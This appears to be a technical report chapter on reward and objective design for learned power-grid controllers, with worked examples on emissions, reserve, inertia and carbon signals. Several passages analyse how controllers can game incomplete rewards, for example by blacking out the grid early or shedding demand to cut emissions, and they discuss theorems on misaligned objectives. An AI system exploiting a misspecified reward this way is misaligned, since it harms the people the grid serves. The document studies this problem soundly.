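For a learned controller, the reward plays the part of the dispatch program's costs and penalties. In RL2Grid, the benchmark built on the French operator's simulator, Marchesini and colleagues use a weighted sum of three terms:

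R = α·R_survive + β·R_overload + η·R_cost

The weights α, β and η determine how much extra cost is worth accepting for a given reduction in line loading.

The controller receives R_survive, a constant scaled to the length of the episode, for every five-minute step in which the grid keeps running. It is the same whether supply was ample or barely sufficient. An episode ends as soon as any demand goes unserved, so the term is also the same whether one town or the whole country loses power.

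R_overload lies between −1 and 1 and adds up the spare capacity on all lines. An overloaded line counts as negative, and a disconnected one brings a fixed penalty. Because the term is a sum, spare capacity on lightly loaded lines can make up for an overload elsewhere. For example, if four of five equal lines are at 50% of their limit and the fifth is at 110%, the spare capacities add up to 4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.9. This scores better than having all five lines at 65%, which avoids any overload but adds up to only 1.75.

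The term also depends only on present flows, so it does not measure whether the grid would survive the loss of another line. The random line failures in the harder tasks partly make up for this, because a controller that leaves no margin tends to fail sooner.

R_cost lies between −1 and 0 and penalizes the controller for redispatch and for energy lost in the lines. Marchesini and colleagues mention no penalty for emissions, missing reserve or curtailed energy. A controller that turned down a wind farm to free up a line could therefore score higher on R_overload without being penalized for the lost wind power itself.

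The weighted sum did not stop overloads. On the 14-substation grid, successful controllers kept large margins across the network overall, but controllers trained without explicit limits still overloaded individual lines. The benchmark's published score would not reflect these overloads because it measures only how long the grid keeps running.

### The score and the baseline controller in L2RPN 2022

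The organisers of the L2RPN competitions separated the score from the reward. Teams could train their controllers on any reward they liked, and the organisers then ranked them by a common score. For the 2022 competition, Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, built this score from three costs:

- Energy losses: the electricity lost as heat in the lines, multiplied by the market price.
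- Operation: the cost of the controller's actions, with a market-based price for changing a plant's output and a fixed price per megawatt-hour for using batteries.
- Blackout: if the grid fails early, the electricity still to be supplied in that scenario, multiplied by the market price.

The score was the average result over the test scenarios, scaled to run from −100 to 100, with 0 for a controller that does nothing.

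The blackout cost uses the market price, which is normally far below any estimate of the value of lost load. It still dominates the score because it covers all the electricity that consumers would have used until the end of the scenario. Serré and colleagues state that a controller that completes a scenario always scores better than one that fails the same scenario. That should hold for most failures, but a blackout in the last five minutes of a week would cost very little, even though consumers would suffer just as much from it as from a blackout on the first day.

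The score does not include emissions, even though the competition's theme was carbon neutrality. The organisers dealt with emissions by generating scenarios in which fossil fuels supply less than 3% of the electricity.

The organisers also trained a baseline controller as a starting point for teams, using PPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Its neural network produced 49 numbers, one for each of the 42 renewable plants it could curtail and the 7 batteries it could charge or discharge. The controller could not raise a gas plant's output or split a substation. A fixed rule reconnected lines.

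The reward was simpler than the score. At the end of each episode, the controller received a reward equal to the fraction of the scenario it had survived. Two controllers that both reached the end would receive the same reward even if one had curtailed 1% of the wind power and the other had curtailed 50%. The reward included no penalty for excessive curtailment, even though turning renewable plants down was one of only two things the network could do.

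A single reward at the end is also hard to learn from. The organisers set the discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, to 0.999. A week has 2,016 five-minute steps, so at the start of a week-long scenario the final reward counts for about 13% of its full value, compared with about two billionths if γ were 0.99.

The trained network tended to change many plants at once, which often broke the simulator's rules and ended the run early. The organisers therefore added a hand-written rule that limits the size of each action. In principle the reward already discouraged abrupt changes, because runs that ended early scored badly. But during training, unlike in the competition, the simulator scaled back actions that were too large, so the reward may have done little to train the network to take smaller ones.

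The baseline also had the usual idle rule. Its threshold was 20% of a line's limit in training, which gave the network plenty of practice, but the best setting in use was 99%. With both rules tuned, the best controller scored 26.80 on the test scenarios. This is clearly better than doing nothing, but the rules and the network produced the score together, so it is weak evidence that a reward for survival is enough by itself.

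### Subtracting a penalty or withholding the reward

Many tasks combine a goal, such as low cost, with limits the controller should respect. *Learning the Optimal Power Flow* (Wolgast and Nieße, 2024) compares two common ways of putting both into one reward. Let C be the cost and P the total penalty, P = Σₖ mₖvₖ, where vₖ is the amount by which an action breaks limit k and mₖ is the penalty per unit.

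One method subtracts the penalty from the reward for the goal:

R = −C − P

The other withholds the goal's reward until the controller meets every limit:

R = −C + k if the controller meets all limits, and R = −P otherwise

Wolgast and Nieße call these methods summation and replacement. The constant k is meant to be large enough that every permitted solution scores better than every forbidden one.

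Suppose a dispatch that respects all limits costs 100, and one that overloads a line by 2% costs 90. Under summation with a penalty of 4 per percentage point, the overload scores −98 and the permitted dispatch −100, so the controller learns to overload the line. A penalty of 6 reverses the result. Under replacement with k = 150, the permitted dispatch scores 50 and the overload scores below zero, whatever the penalty, but the controller learns nothing about cost until it finds a permitted dispatch.

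The comparison used two simulated tasks. In voltage control, the controller set the reactive power of 5 generators to reduce losses and payments. In economic dispatch, it set the output of 42 generators to reduce cost, and a limit on imports meant it had to meet demand with those generators.

The goal and the limits conflict more in some tasks than in others. Wolgast and Nieße tried 1,000 random actions in each task and measured the correlation between cost and violations. It was +0.78 in voltage control, where actions that broke limits also tended to be expensive, and −0.42 in economic dispatch, where they tended to save money. Breaking limits probably saves money in dispatch because the cheapest way to run the 42 generators is to turn them down, and only the limits make them produce enough.

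For each reward, they trained ten controllers and tested them on 6,720 situations. They measured how often a controller broke a limit and, when it didn't, how far its cost exceeded the optimum. They also tried summation with a penalty ten times higher, and replacement with two values of k, one based on the average cost of random actions and one on the worst.

In both tasks, the controllers trained using summation with the original penalty had the lowest costs and broke limits most often. In voltage control, summation with a tenfold higher penalty led to lower costs and fewer broken limits than replacement with the average-based k. In economic dispatch, the median controller broke limits almost equally often with these two rewards, in 0.126% of situations with the higher penalty and 0.097% with replacement, a difference of about two situations out of 6,720. But the controllers trained with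 replacement had clearly lower costs and varied less from run to run.

Controllers trained using replacement with k based on the worst case usually kept within the limits best, but at the highest cost. The method was also unstable. In economic dispatch, two of the ten controllers trained with this seemingly cautious reward broke limits in 26% and 69% of situations, and a designer who trained only one could have ended up with either.

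Wolgast and Nieße attribute the pattern to how the goal and the limits are correlated. If the two agree, summation helps because the controller learns about both from every action. If they conflict, replacement prevents the controller from lowering costs by violating limits. Wolgast and Nieße tested only two tasks and one learning algorithm, which is a narrow basis for a general rule, and they recommend trying both methods on any new problem. The case that matters most for withheld generation resembles their economic dispatch task, because producing too little costs less unless a limit forbids it.

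### Searching for a reward automatically

Wolgast and Nieße (2025), in *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design*, replaced the choice between the two methods with a formula that covers both:

R = (1 − w)·G + w·H

- G = −C if the controller meets all limits, and −ψC otherwise
- H = r₁ if the controller meets all limits, and −P − r₂ otherwise

The weight w determines how much the limits count relative to the goal. The formula subtracts a penalty when ψ = 1 and r₁ = r₂ = 0, and withholds the goal's reward when ψ = 0 and r₁ is positive. If ψ is between 0 and 1, a controller that breaks a limit can still learn something about cost.

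A search program then varied 15 settings in all, including these, the training data and the measurements the controller receives. For each of five tasks, it tried 100 designs and trained three controllers with each design. The search produced a set of designs that no other design beats on both cost and limit violations. Someone still has to choose one design from this set, and so decide how many violations a given saving is worth.

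The automatic search beat every hand-made design in economic dispatch and voltage control, by a wide margin in the latter. In load shedding, all the hand-made designs did poorly at staying within limits, even those with a high penalty weight. The best automatic designs found permitted solutions in 7% more situations than a conventional solver. Wolgast and Nieße attribute this improvement mainly to training on more randomly generated grid states. A controller that keeps breaking limits may therefore need changes to settings other than the penalty.

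The same reward can also lead to a different balance between goal and limits when the learning algorithm changes. Wolgast and Nieße ran the search with one algorithm and then trained a different one on the winning design for economic dispatch. The new controllers respected the limits almost perfectly, but their costs were the highest of the four combinations in the test.

The search scores each design by the cost and limits that people gave it. In one of the five tasks, for example, the goal is to maximise renewable output. A search can find a reward that makes controllers better at this, but it cannot test whether the goal was right or whether someone forgot to include a limit on reserve.

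### Weighted sums, strict priorities and hard constraints

Suppose an operator wants 300 MW of reserve for the evening but has 200 MW. Starting a gas plant would supply the missing 100 MW and cost £50,000.

With a weighted sum, whether the plant starts depends on the penalty for each missing megawatt. At £400 per megawatt, the shortage costs £40,000 and the plant stays off. At £600, it costs £60,000 and the plant starts. The requirement is therefore a soft constraint, which the program may break at a stated penalty.

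Under a strict priority order, the program does not trade reserve against cost. It first makes the reserve shortage as small as possible, then compares the costs of the remaining solutions, so it starts the gas plant at any price if that reduces the shortage. Very high penalties, such as AEMO's, approximate this order, but only as long as lower-ranked penalties do not add up to more than a higher-ranked one.

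A hard constraint may never be broken, so the program rejects every solution with less than 300 MW of reserve and starts the gas plant, as it does with a strict priority order. The results differ if the gas plant has broken down and the only substitute can supply 60 MW. With a strict priority order, the program starts the substitute and accepts a reserve shortage of 40 MW. The program finds no solution if the reserve is a hard constraint, and the operator has to relax the limit or decide without the program.

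When forecasts are uncertain, replacement rewards do not strictly prioritise staying within the grid's limits over reducing cost. With k = 150 again, suppose a safe action costs 100 and earns a reward of 50. A riskier action costs 98 and earns 52, but has a 1% chance of breaking a limit and earning −20 instead. Its average reward is 0.99 × 52 − 0.01 × 20, or about 51.3, which is higher than the safe action's 50. Training maximises the average reward, so the controller learns to choose the riskier action.

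Designers can make violations rarer with a larger k or a higher penalty, and constrained reinforcement learning replaces fixed penalties with ones that adjust during training. None of these methods turns a limit into a hard constraint, because a low reward makes an action less likely but not impossible. To rule an action out, designers have to restrict what the controller can do, as the L2RPN organisers did when they limited the changes their baseline controller could make.

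## What goes wrong when the objective is to minimise emissions

A program that only minimises emissions turns off every fossil-fuelled plant, because a plant that is off emits nothing. Whether consumers then lose power depends on what else the designers specified. For example, in a small hypothetical grid, demand is 1,000 MW for one hour, wind farms supply 500 MW, and two plants can supply the rest.

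| Plant | Highest output | Fuel cost per MWh | Emissions per MWh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coal | 300 MW | €30 | 0.9 t |
| Gas | 400 MW | €50 | 0.4 t |

### Power balance as a missing, hard or soft constraint

With p_c and p_g for the output of the coal and gas plants, the simplest emissions objective is

minimise 0.9p_c + 0.4p_g

subject to 0 ≤ p_c ≤ 300 and 0 ≤ p_g ≤ 400

The solution is to run neither plant. This leaves 500 MW of demand unserved, although 700 MW of capacity is available.

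Adding p_c + p_g = 500 as a hard constraint solves the problem. The gas plant now runs at its full 400 MW and the coal plant supplies the other 100 MW. This emits 250 t, compared with 350 t for the cheapest dispatch, which uses 300 MW of coal and 200 MW of gas. The cleaner dispatch costs €4,000 more, or €40 for each tonne avoided. No dispatch that serves everyone emits less, so any result below 250 t on this grid means that some consumers have lost power.

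Real dispatch programs usually make the balance a soft constraint. With a carbon price P, a value of lost load V and unserved demand s, the problem becomes

minimise Σᵢ (cᵢ + P·eᵢ)pᵢ + V·s

subject to p_c + p_g + s = 500, s ≥ 0 and the plant limits

where cᵢ is the fuel cost of plant i and eᵢ its emissions per megawatt-hour. Each megawatt-hour from the plant costs cᵢ + P·eᵢ and saves V, so the program withholds the plant if

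P > (V − cᵢ) / eᵢ

| Value of lost load per MWh | Coal plant stays off above | Gas plant stays off above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €10,000 | €11,100 per tonne | €24,900 per tonne |
| €60 | €33 per tonne | €25 per tonne |

Carbon prices are far below the figures in the first row. Olsen, Dvorkin and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Carbon Taxes for Emissions Targets in the Electricity Sector*, cite a 2017 World Bank count in which prices ranged from $1 to $140 per tonne. They also solved a problem of this kind on a modified model of New England's grid, with lost load priced at $10,000 per megawatt-hour, and found that shedding load was economical only at very high tax rates.

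Ordinary carbon prices can produce the result in the second row. At €30 per tonne, a megawatt-hour costs €57 from coal and €62 from gas. With lost load priced at €60, the program runs the coal plant at full output, sheds 200 MW and leaves the cleaner gas plant idle because its fuel is more expensive. Emissions are 270 t, which is 20 t more than in the least-emission dispatch that served everyone.

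Designers sometimes value unserved demand at the market price of electricity, as the organisers of the 2022 L2RPN competition did in their score. A normal market price is €60 per MWh, and no regulator would value unserved demand that low.

### Scaling and early blackouts in a learned controller's reward

Designers of learned controllers often scale each term of a reward to a similar range before weighting it, and this can hide a low value of lost load. On the invented grid, the plants emit at most 430 t an hour and demand is 1,000 MW. Scaling by these figures and weighting both terms equally gives

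R = −(emissions / 430) − (unserved demand / 1,000)

One megawatt-hour of unserved demand now counts as much as 0.43 t of emissions. The gas plant emits 0.4 t per megawatt-hour, so running it improves the reward. The coal plant emits 0.9 t, so the best policy leaves it off and sheds 100 MW of demand. The best policy would run the coal plant only if the weight on unserved demand were more than 2.1 times the weight on emissions.

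Another problem is that a reward equal to minus the emissions is negative at every step, and in many simulators a blackout ends the episode. Suppose demand and wind stay the same for a week. The lowest-emission dispatch that serves everyone then earns a reward of −250 an hour, or −42,000 in total. A controller that blacks out the grid in the first hour gets a total of −430 at worst. Training therefore favours the early blackout unless the designers add a large penalty for it or a bonus for every hour survived.

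This can happen even though the simulator enforces power balance, because it does so by ending the run. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) warns of the same risk when rewards are too negative, and uses a reward that is positive in most situations. It doesn't describe a controller that learned to end the run early.

### Reserve with no value in the objective

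Suppose power balance is a hard constraint and wind now supplies 700 MW, so the plants need to produce 300 MW. The coal plant takes hours to start and cannot run below 100 MW. Emissions are 120 t an hour if the gas plant runs alone, and 170 t an hour if the coal plant runs at its minimum and the gas plant supplies the other 200 MW. A program that minimises emissions turns the coal plant off, and nobody loses power.

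Then the wind drops by 200 MW. The gas plant can add only 100 MW, so the grid is 100 MW short until the coal plant has started. If the coal plant had been running, the two plants could have met the whole 500 MW. Its spare capacity would have served as reserve, but the objective gave reserve no value.

Keeping the coal plant on isn't free, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the drop is. At a carbon price of €100, the extra 50 t cost €5,000 an hour, while replacing 100 MWh of gas with coal saves €2,000 in fuel. The net cost is €3,000 an hour. An hour's shortage of 100 MW costs €1 million if lost load is valued at €10,000 per megawatt-hour. If q is the chance of the drop in any given hour, keeping the coal plant on pays when

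q × €1,000,000 > €3,000, or q > 0.3%

This ignores the fuel burned during the drop. A chance of 0.3% an hour means about one such drop every two weeks. At a carbon price of €200, the break-even rises to 0.8% an hour, or about one drop every five days. A program that counts only emissions and plans for the forecast wind turns the coal plant off however likely the drop is.

A requirement for 200 MW of reserve would have kept the coal plant on, because the gas plant alone has only 100 MW to spare. If a battery could supply the other 100 MW until the coal plant had started, the grid could cover the same drop, and turning the coal plant off would be the right decision.

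### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied in general what happens when an objective leaves out something people value. They describe the state of the world by L attributes, such as clean air or reliable power, and give the optimiser an objective that mentions only J of them, with J < L. Their model rests on these assumptions:

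- People's utility, U, rises strictly with every attribute.
- Physical limits take the form C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state and C also rises strictly with every attribute. Reducing one attribute therefore always makes room for more of another.
- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- The objective rises strictly with each attribute it mentions and ignores the others.

The functions are also continuous. The first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound. If an omitted attribute were above its bound, the optimiser could lower it slightly, which would let it raise an attribute included in the objective. That would increase the objective, so the state could not have been final.

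The second theorem concerns how low utility can fall. Its condition is that, for any utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if optimising any incomplete objective eventually lowers utility to any chosen level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

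On the invented grid, the attributes could be avoided emissions, served demand and spare capacity. The second assumption holds only in part. Applied literally, the first theorem would put served demand at zero, but the solution without a balance constraint still serves 500 MW, because turning off wind farms avoids no emissions. The gas plant also keeps 100 MW of spare capacity, because unused capacity on a running plant emits nothing. Minimising emissions reduces only the services that cause emissions. The second theorem's unlimited loss does not apply here either, because the worst outcome, every consumer losing power, is a terrible but finite loss.

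One peer reviewer, whose comments appear in NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), similarly objected that the strict-increase assumptions "are doing a lot of work".

Later theory also describes milder outcomes. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), as an optimiser pushes a substitute measure ever higher, the real goal may also rise to its maximum, stop improving or get worse. On the invented grid, cutting the first 100 t below the emissions of the cheapest dispatch costs €40 a tonne, and nobody loses power. With lost load valued at €10,000 per megawatt-hour, every further tonne costs more than €11,000. An emissions objective can therefore look good in early tests and do harm only when the program cuts emissions further.

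*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a proof that a sufficiently capable optimiser causes catastrophe unless its designers specify the reward in astronomical detail. An optimiser with sufficiently limited capability can still improve on the present, even with an imperfect reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted attributes at their current values while optimising the rest. Another reviewer pointed out that this is often undesirable in a changing world. On a grid, the right amount of reserve changes with the weather, so a fixed amount would waste fuel on calm days and be too small on gusty ones.

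The other remedy is to let people revise the objective at regular intervals, before the optimiser has moved far, each time including the attributes that matter most at that moment. The same reviewer objected that the designers would have to know which attributes those are, and that a large part of the difficulty is that people often don't. Grid operators know more than most people about this, because they have learned from earlier blackouts what the grid needs.

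### The objection that engineers would not omit power balance

A fourth reviewer rejected the whole set-up, arguing that engineers build AI agents for specific tasks, and that part of the job is to write an objective for the task and test whether the resulting performance is acceptable. On this view, no competent grid engineer would leave out power balance, so the first version of the worked example is a straw man.

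The objection is largely right about power balance. Olsen and colleagues trace minimum-emission dispatch back to the 1970s, when researchers wanted to limit local air pollution. Their own program includes power balance with a price on shed load. It also requires the thermal plants that are running to keep spare capacity equal to 3% of demand, plus 5% of renewable output, plus the size of the largest generator. This reserve is a hard constraint, so it applies at any carbon price.

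Some researchers who build learned controllers are equally careful. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of test problems for reinforcement learning, includes a unit commitment task whose reward penalises both shed load and missing reserve. The paper also lists a shutdown cost, but its formula for the total reward omits it. The omission is probably a misprint and would do little harm here, but it shows how a term can disappear from a formula without anyone noticing.

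The objection is weaker for other requirements, such as reserve, which designers may leave out or cover only in part. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a task in which a controller commits and dispatches 54 generators. The reward is minus the operating cost, and the simulator records reserve shortfalls separately as a safety cost. An algorithm for constrained problems uses both numbers, but a standard algorithm uses only the reward, so it would learn nothing about reserve.

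Their data-centre task comes closer to an emissions objective. Its reward combines energy use, operating cost and carbon emissions, while unfinished computing work counts as a separate safety cost. The data centre can therefore earn a higher reward by computing less. Pan and colleagues separate the two so that researchers can measure each one, but a controller trained on the reward alone would have an incomplete objective.

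Inertia is easier to miss, because a reserve requirement in megawatts doesn't cover it. Suppose the machines in each plant on the invented grid store 4 megawatt-seconds per megawatt of capacity, the wind farms add no inertia, and a 100 MW wind farm suddenly fails. With only the gas plant running, frequency would fall at about 1.6 Hz per second and reach 48.8 Hz, where British relays start to disconnect consumers, in under 0.8 seconds. With both plants running, it would take about 1.3 seconds. The gas plant has exactly the 100 MW of reserve needed to replace the wind farm, so a reserve check against this failure would pass. But a turbine may need several seconds to deliver that power, and the relays could already have disconnected consumers by then.

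Even a reward that includes what happens after a fault may cover only one type of instability. *Fast-Converged Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Dispatch of Large-Scale Power Systems* (2023) describes a dispatch controller whose reward depends on cost only if the grid passes every check. An action that leads to instability after a fault scores between −500 and −999, and one that breaks a normal operating limit scores no lower than −499. However, the stability check covers only whether the generators stay in step with each other. Developers could add other checks to the simulator without redesigning the reward, but they would have to know which ones were missing.

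### The hours after the planning horizon

An objective can include every relevant cost but cover too short a period. Suppose it is noon on the invented grid, the coal plant is off and needs six hours to start, and a perfect forecast shows wind falling from 700 MW to 500 MW at six o'clock. A program that plans four hours ahead doesn't account for the drop until two o'clock. If it starts the coal plant then, the plant is ready at eight, and the grid is 100 MW short for two hours. At €10,000 per megawatt-hour, the 200 MWh of unserved demand costs €2 million. Planning six hours ahead would have avoided the shortage.

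In *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026) measured a similar effect in simulation. The benchmark is a simplified model of the Irish grid in which a program has to schedule 51 thermal generators over 72 hours. Pramita and O'Sullivan took near-optimal schedules for 100 test cases and compared different ways of setting the running plants' output.

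A program that optimised each hour separately left an average of 5.8 MWh of demand unserved per case, because it could not raise slow plants' output ahead of a steep rise in demand. A program that looked four hours ahead left less than 0.01 MWh unserved. Both programs had the same plants on and the same price for unserved demand, so the difference came only from how far ahead they looked.

Looking six hours ahead worked less well than looking four hours ahead, because the program assumed that the plants currently running would stay on for the whole window. That assumption becomes less realistic as the window gets longer.

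### Evidence from simulations

The most direct evidence on carbon prices comes from *Reinforcement Learning and Tree Search Methods for the Unit Commitment Problem* (de Mars, 2022). De Mars trained a policy to suggest promising schedules for 30 generators and combined it with a search program that chose among them. The reward was the negative of the total fuel, carbon, start-up and lost-load costs. The table shows the results over 20 test days.

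| Carbon price per tonne | Emissions, kt | Average capacity running | Start-ups | Chance of losing load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 1,638 | 4,166 MW | 426 | 0.10% |
| $25 | 1,283 | 4,305 MW | 280 | 0.09% |
| $50 | 1,254 | 4,461 MW | 121 | 0.22% |

Raising the carbon price from $25 to $50 cut emissions by only about 2%, while the chance of losing load more than doubled. The cause is unclear. A higher carbon price makes lost load cheaper relative to fuel, as in the threshold formula, but the program kept more capacity running, not less, which de Mars describes as unexpected. Withheld generation alone therefore does not explain the result. De Mars trained only one policy for each price, so chance differences in training may have contributed.

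Learned controllers can also make the opposite mistake and run too many generators. In Pramita and O'Sullivan's experiments, the objective was to minimise cost, with unserved demand priced at $12,533 per megawatt-hour and no emissions term. Controllers trained from scratch kept about 25 to 30 generators running on average, when a near-optimal schedule needed 12.9. Their fuel and start-up costs were 39% to 64% higher.

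Pramita and O'Sullivan attribute much of this to the randomness of training. The controller decides on each generator separately and sometimes turns one off by chance, so it learns to keep others running in case that happens. Some controllers still left more than 3% of demand unserved, so running many generators does not guarantee a reliable supply.

The same experiments show that a score that omits unserved demand can favour the worse of two rules. The first rule turned on the cheapest generators until their capacity just matched demand. Its fuel and start-up costs were only 1.6% above those of the near-optimal schedule, but it left 215 MWh of demand unserved per case. With unserved demand priced in, its total cost was 24.3% above the near-optimal schedule. The second rule added a 20% margin, which raised fuel and start-up costs to 7.1% above the near-optimal schedule but lowered the total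 cost to 10.1% above it.

In one comparison, a schedule appeared 7.4% cheaper than the near-optimal one, but it served only 93.4% of demand. It came from a version of the grid that also had hydropower and storage, which the grid in the comparison lacked.

*Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction* (2026) describes a learned controller for a simulated car park with 25 chargers. The controller's reward penalises emissions, so leaving cars uncharged would improve it. To prevent such "trivial emission reductions", the designers added a penalty that applies when cars have on average less than 80% of the charge their drivers want. The penalty is zero above 80%, so supplying the rest does not improve the reward. The designers tried several combinations of weights and kept the one with the most balanced trade-offs. The reward has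 the same structure as in the worked example, although the service at risk is charging rather than generation.

### The lack of operational cases

There is no known case of a learned controller on a real grid withholding needed generation because of an emissions objective. This is only weak evidence that such controllers are safe, because few, if any, are known to switch lines or dispatch power plants on real grids without human approval.

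The closest parallel in practice involves officials rather than software. In 2010, local governments in China cut off electricity to meet energy-saving targets. According to The Diplomat's *Saving Energy, China Style* (2010), some counties in Hebei province did this after cutting consumption by only 0.9% in the first half of the year, against a target of 6.6% for the whole year. Watts reports in *Chinese County Resorts to Blackouts in Pursuit of Energy Efficiency* that one of them, Anping, cut power to homes, factories and public buildings for 22 hours every three days. Traffic lights went dark and hospitals lost power. AP's *China Blackouts Factories, Villages To Meet Energy Targets* describes cuts in other areas that idled steel mills and mobile phone factories.

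The target measured energy use, not the services people get from it, so cutting off their electricity counted as progress. Shine's *Energy measures spark controversy* reports that Anping's government cancelled its plan after a public outcry and an investigation by the national planning agency. Zaoqiang, another county in Hebei, nevertheless limited homes and factories to four hours of electricity a day to meet its energy target.

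## Why the choice of emissions measure matters

The objectives in the last section added up what each power plant emits. The owner of a data centre or a battery can't do that, because they don't know which plants will respond when they use more or less power. Their software follows a published number, in tonnes or kilograms of CO2 per megawatt-hour, and shifts consumption to times or places where that number is low. Several such numbers exist, and following the wrong one can raise emissions. Nearly all the evidence comes from studies of flexible demand, meaning consumers who can choose when or where they use electricity, so it applies only partly to a controller that sets the output of power plants.

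### Average, marginal and long-run rates

Average carbon intensity is a grid's total emissions divided by its total consumption over the same period. The marginal emissions rate is the change in emissions when demand at a given place and time changes by one unit. Economic dispatch uses the cheapest plants first, so a small rise in demand is usually met by the cheapest plant that can still produce more. Nuclear plants and wind farms usually already run at full available output, so they lower the average but rarely affect the marginal rate. *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (Cote and Sun, 2025) reports an average of about 202 kg per megawatt-hour and a marginal rate of about 672 kg per megawatt-hour in a simulation of the western United States.

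The marginal rate also varies from place to place, because a full line can prevent the cheapest plant from serving a particular town. Cote and Sun define the locational marginal emissions at point n of a grid as

LMEₙ = dE / dLₙ

where E is the emissions of the whole grid and Lₙ is the demand at n minus any generation there. The rate can even be negative, if extra demand at n relieves a full line and lets a wind farm produce more.

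All these marginal rates are short-run, because they treat the existing power plants and lines as fixed. A long-run marginal rate also counts the plants that companies build or close because demand has changed. To calculate it, Gagnon and Cole (2022), in *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid*, ran a planning model of the United States twice, the second time with 5% more demand, and compared the results over 20 years:

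long-run rate = [Σₜ (E′ₜ − Eₜ) / (1 + d)ᵗ] / [Σₜ (D′ₜ − Dₜ) / (1 + d)ᵗ]

Here Eₜ and Dₜ are emissions and consumption in year t, the primes mark the run with extra demand, and d is a discount rate of 3%.

### How average and marginal rates can disagree

On the invented grid from the last section, demand is 1,000 MW and the dispatch program uses the cheaper coal plant before the gas plant.

| | Windy hour | Calm hour |
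| --- | --- | --- |
| Wind | 800 MW | 500 MW |
| Coal, 0.9 t per MWh | 200 MW | 300 MW (full) |
| Gas, 0.4 t per MWh | 0 MW | 200 MW |
| Total emissions | 180 t | 350 t |
| Average intensity per MWh | 0.18 t | 0.35 t |
| Marginal rate per MWh | 0.9 t | 0.4 t |

If a data centre follows the average and moves 50 MWh of work from the calm hour to the windy one, emissions rise by 25 t, despite an expected saving of 8.5 t. The gas plant produces 50 MWh less in the calm hour, which saves 20 t, but the coal plant produces 50 MWh more in the windy hour, which adds 45 t. Moving the work the other way would have cut emissions by 25 t. The two measures would agree if there were so much wind that the operator had to curtail some of it, because extra demand would then cause no emissions.

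Researchers have been concerned since at least 2020 that data centres could cause this problem. In *The Environmental Potential of Hyper-Scale Data Centers*, Lindberg, Lesieutre and Roald (2020) simulated a 73-node test grid with eleven large data centres. The grid's emissions rose by 0.09% when the data centres moved 80 MW of load from regions with a high average emissions intensity to regions with a lower one, but fell by 2.29% when they used locational marginal emissions rates to decide where to move load.

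### Jiang and colleagues' three-bus model

Jiang, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Can Carbon-Aware Electric Load Shifting Reduce Emissions?*, studied consumers who reduce their demand when average carbon intensity is high. Their smallest model has three buses, or connection points, each with one generator and one consumer. The consumers can use between 32 and 48 MW in total and value a megawatt-hour at $18 to $21. They act as if they paid $20 for each tonne of emissions that the average intensity assigns to them. The model has two cases, which differ only in which generators are clean.

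| Generator | Capacity | Cost per MWh | Emissions per MWh, first case | Emissions per MWh, second case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bus 3 | 25 MW | $6 | 1.0 t | 0.2 t |
| Bus 1 | 20 MW | $8 | 0.6 t | 0.6 t |
| Bus 2 | 10 MW | $10 | 0.2 t | 1.0 t |

In the first case, where cheap power is dirty, demand fell by a third, from 48 to 32 MW, but emissions fell by only about a fifth, from 37 to 29.2 t an hour. (The generator data give 37.6 t for the starting point.) Average emissions were about 0.91 t per megawatt-hour, which added $18 to a price of $8. No consumer would pay that much, so all of them cut their demand to the minimum. But the market turns down the most expensive generators first, so the cut fell on the cleanest generator and then on the middle one, while the dirtiest stayed at full output. As a result, each megawatt-hour cut saved only about half a tonne.

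In the second case, where cheap power is clean, demand fell only to 46.7 MW and emissions fell from 20 to 18.7 t. Each megawatt-hour given up avoided a tonne of emissions, because the most expensive generator was also the dirtiest. But average emissions were only 0.4 t per megawatt-hour, which added $8 to a price of $10, and only the consumer with the lowest valuation cut back. Using the average therefore led consumers to cut demand more in the first case, where each megawatt-hour given up reduced emissions less.

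The consumers in this model can only reduce their demand, so following average emissions never raises total emissions, although it can when consumers move demand elsewhere. On a larger test grid with 73 buses, following the average worked fairly well once consumers put a high enough price on carbon. At $80 to $100 per tonne, demand fell by 4.6% and emissions by 10.7%, but neither changed at $10 to $40.

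### The Texas simulation

The most realistic comparison of signals comes from Google and the engineering firm Electric Power Engineers. In *Reducing electric grid emissions using flexible data centers*, Chen, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) used a close replica of the Texas day-ahead market with nearly 8,900 buses, calibrated to the actual dispatch of 2023. They simulated every day of that year, first with a data centre that used a constant 400 MW and then with a flexible one. Each day, the flexible data centre used 480 MW in the nine hours that a signal ranked best, 320 MW in the nine worst and 400 MW in the other six, so its daily consumption was the same as the constant data centre's.

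They tested two sites separately. The northern site, where Google has a data centre, is in the zone with the most wind and solar power. The eastern site is in a zone with plenty of coal and gas and hardly any renewables. The table shows how much the whole grid's CO2 emissions fell over the year compared with constant consumption. A negative number means that emissions rose.

| Signal | Northern site, kt | Eastern site, kt |
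| --- | --- | --- |
| Average carbon intensity of the grid | 10.9 | −8.8 |
| Marginal rate estimated by WattTime, a data provider | 10.2 | 1.6 |
| Wind and solar output in the zone | 17.8 | −4.3 |
| Local electricity price | 20.8 | 6.3 |
| Rule that switches between signals | 42.9 | 18.9 |
| Unattainable optimum | 65.4 | 36.4 |

The optimum is unattainable because finding it requires the operator's network model and the generators' confidential bids. Even at the northern site, the optimal reduction is only about 0.04% of the Texas grid's emissions, though that is 5.8% of the emissions that average-based accounting assigns to the data centre.

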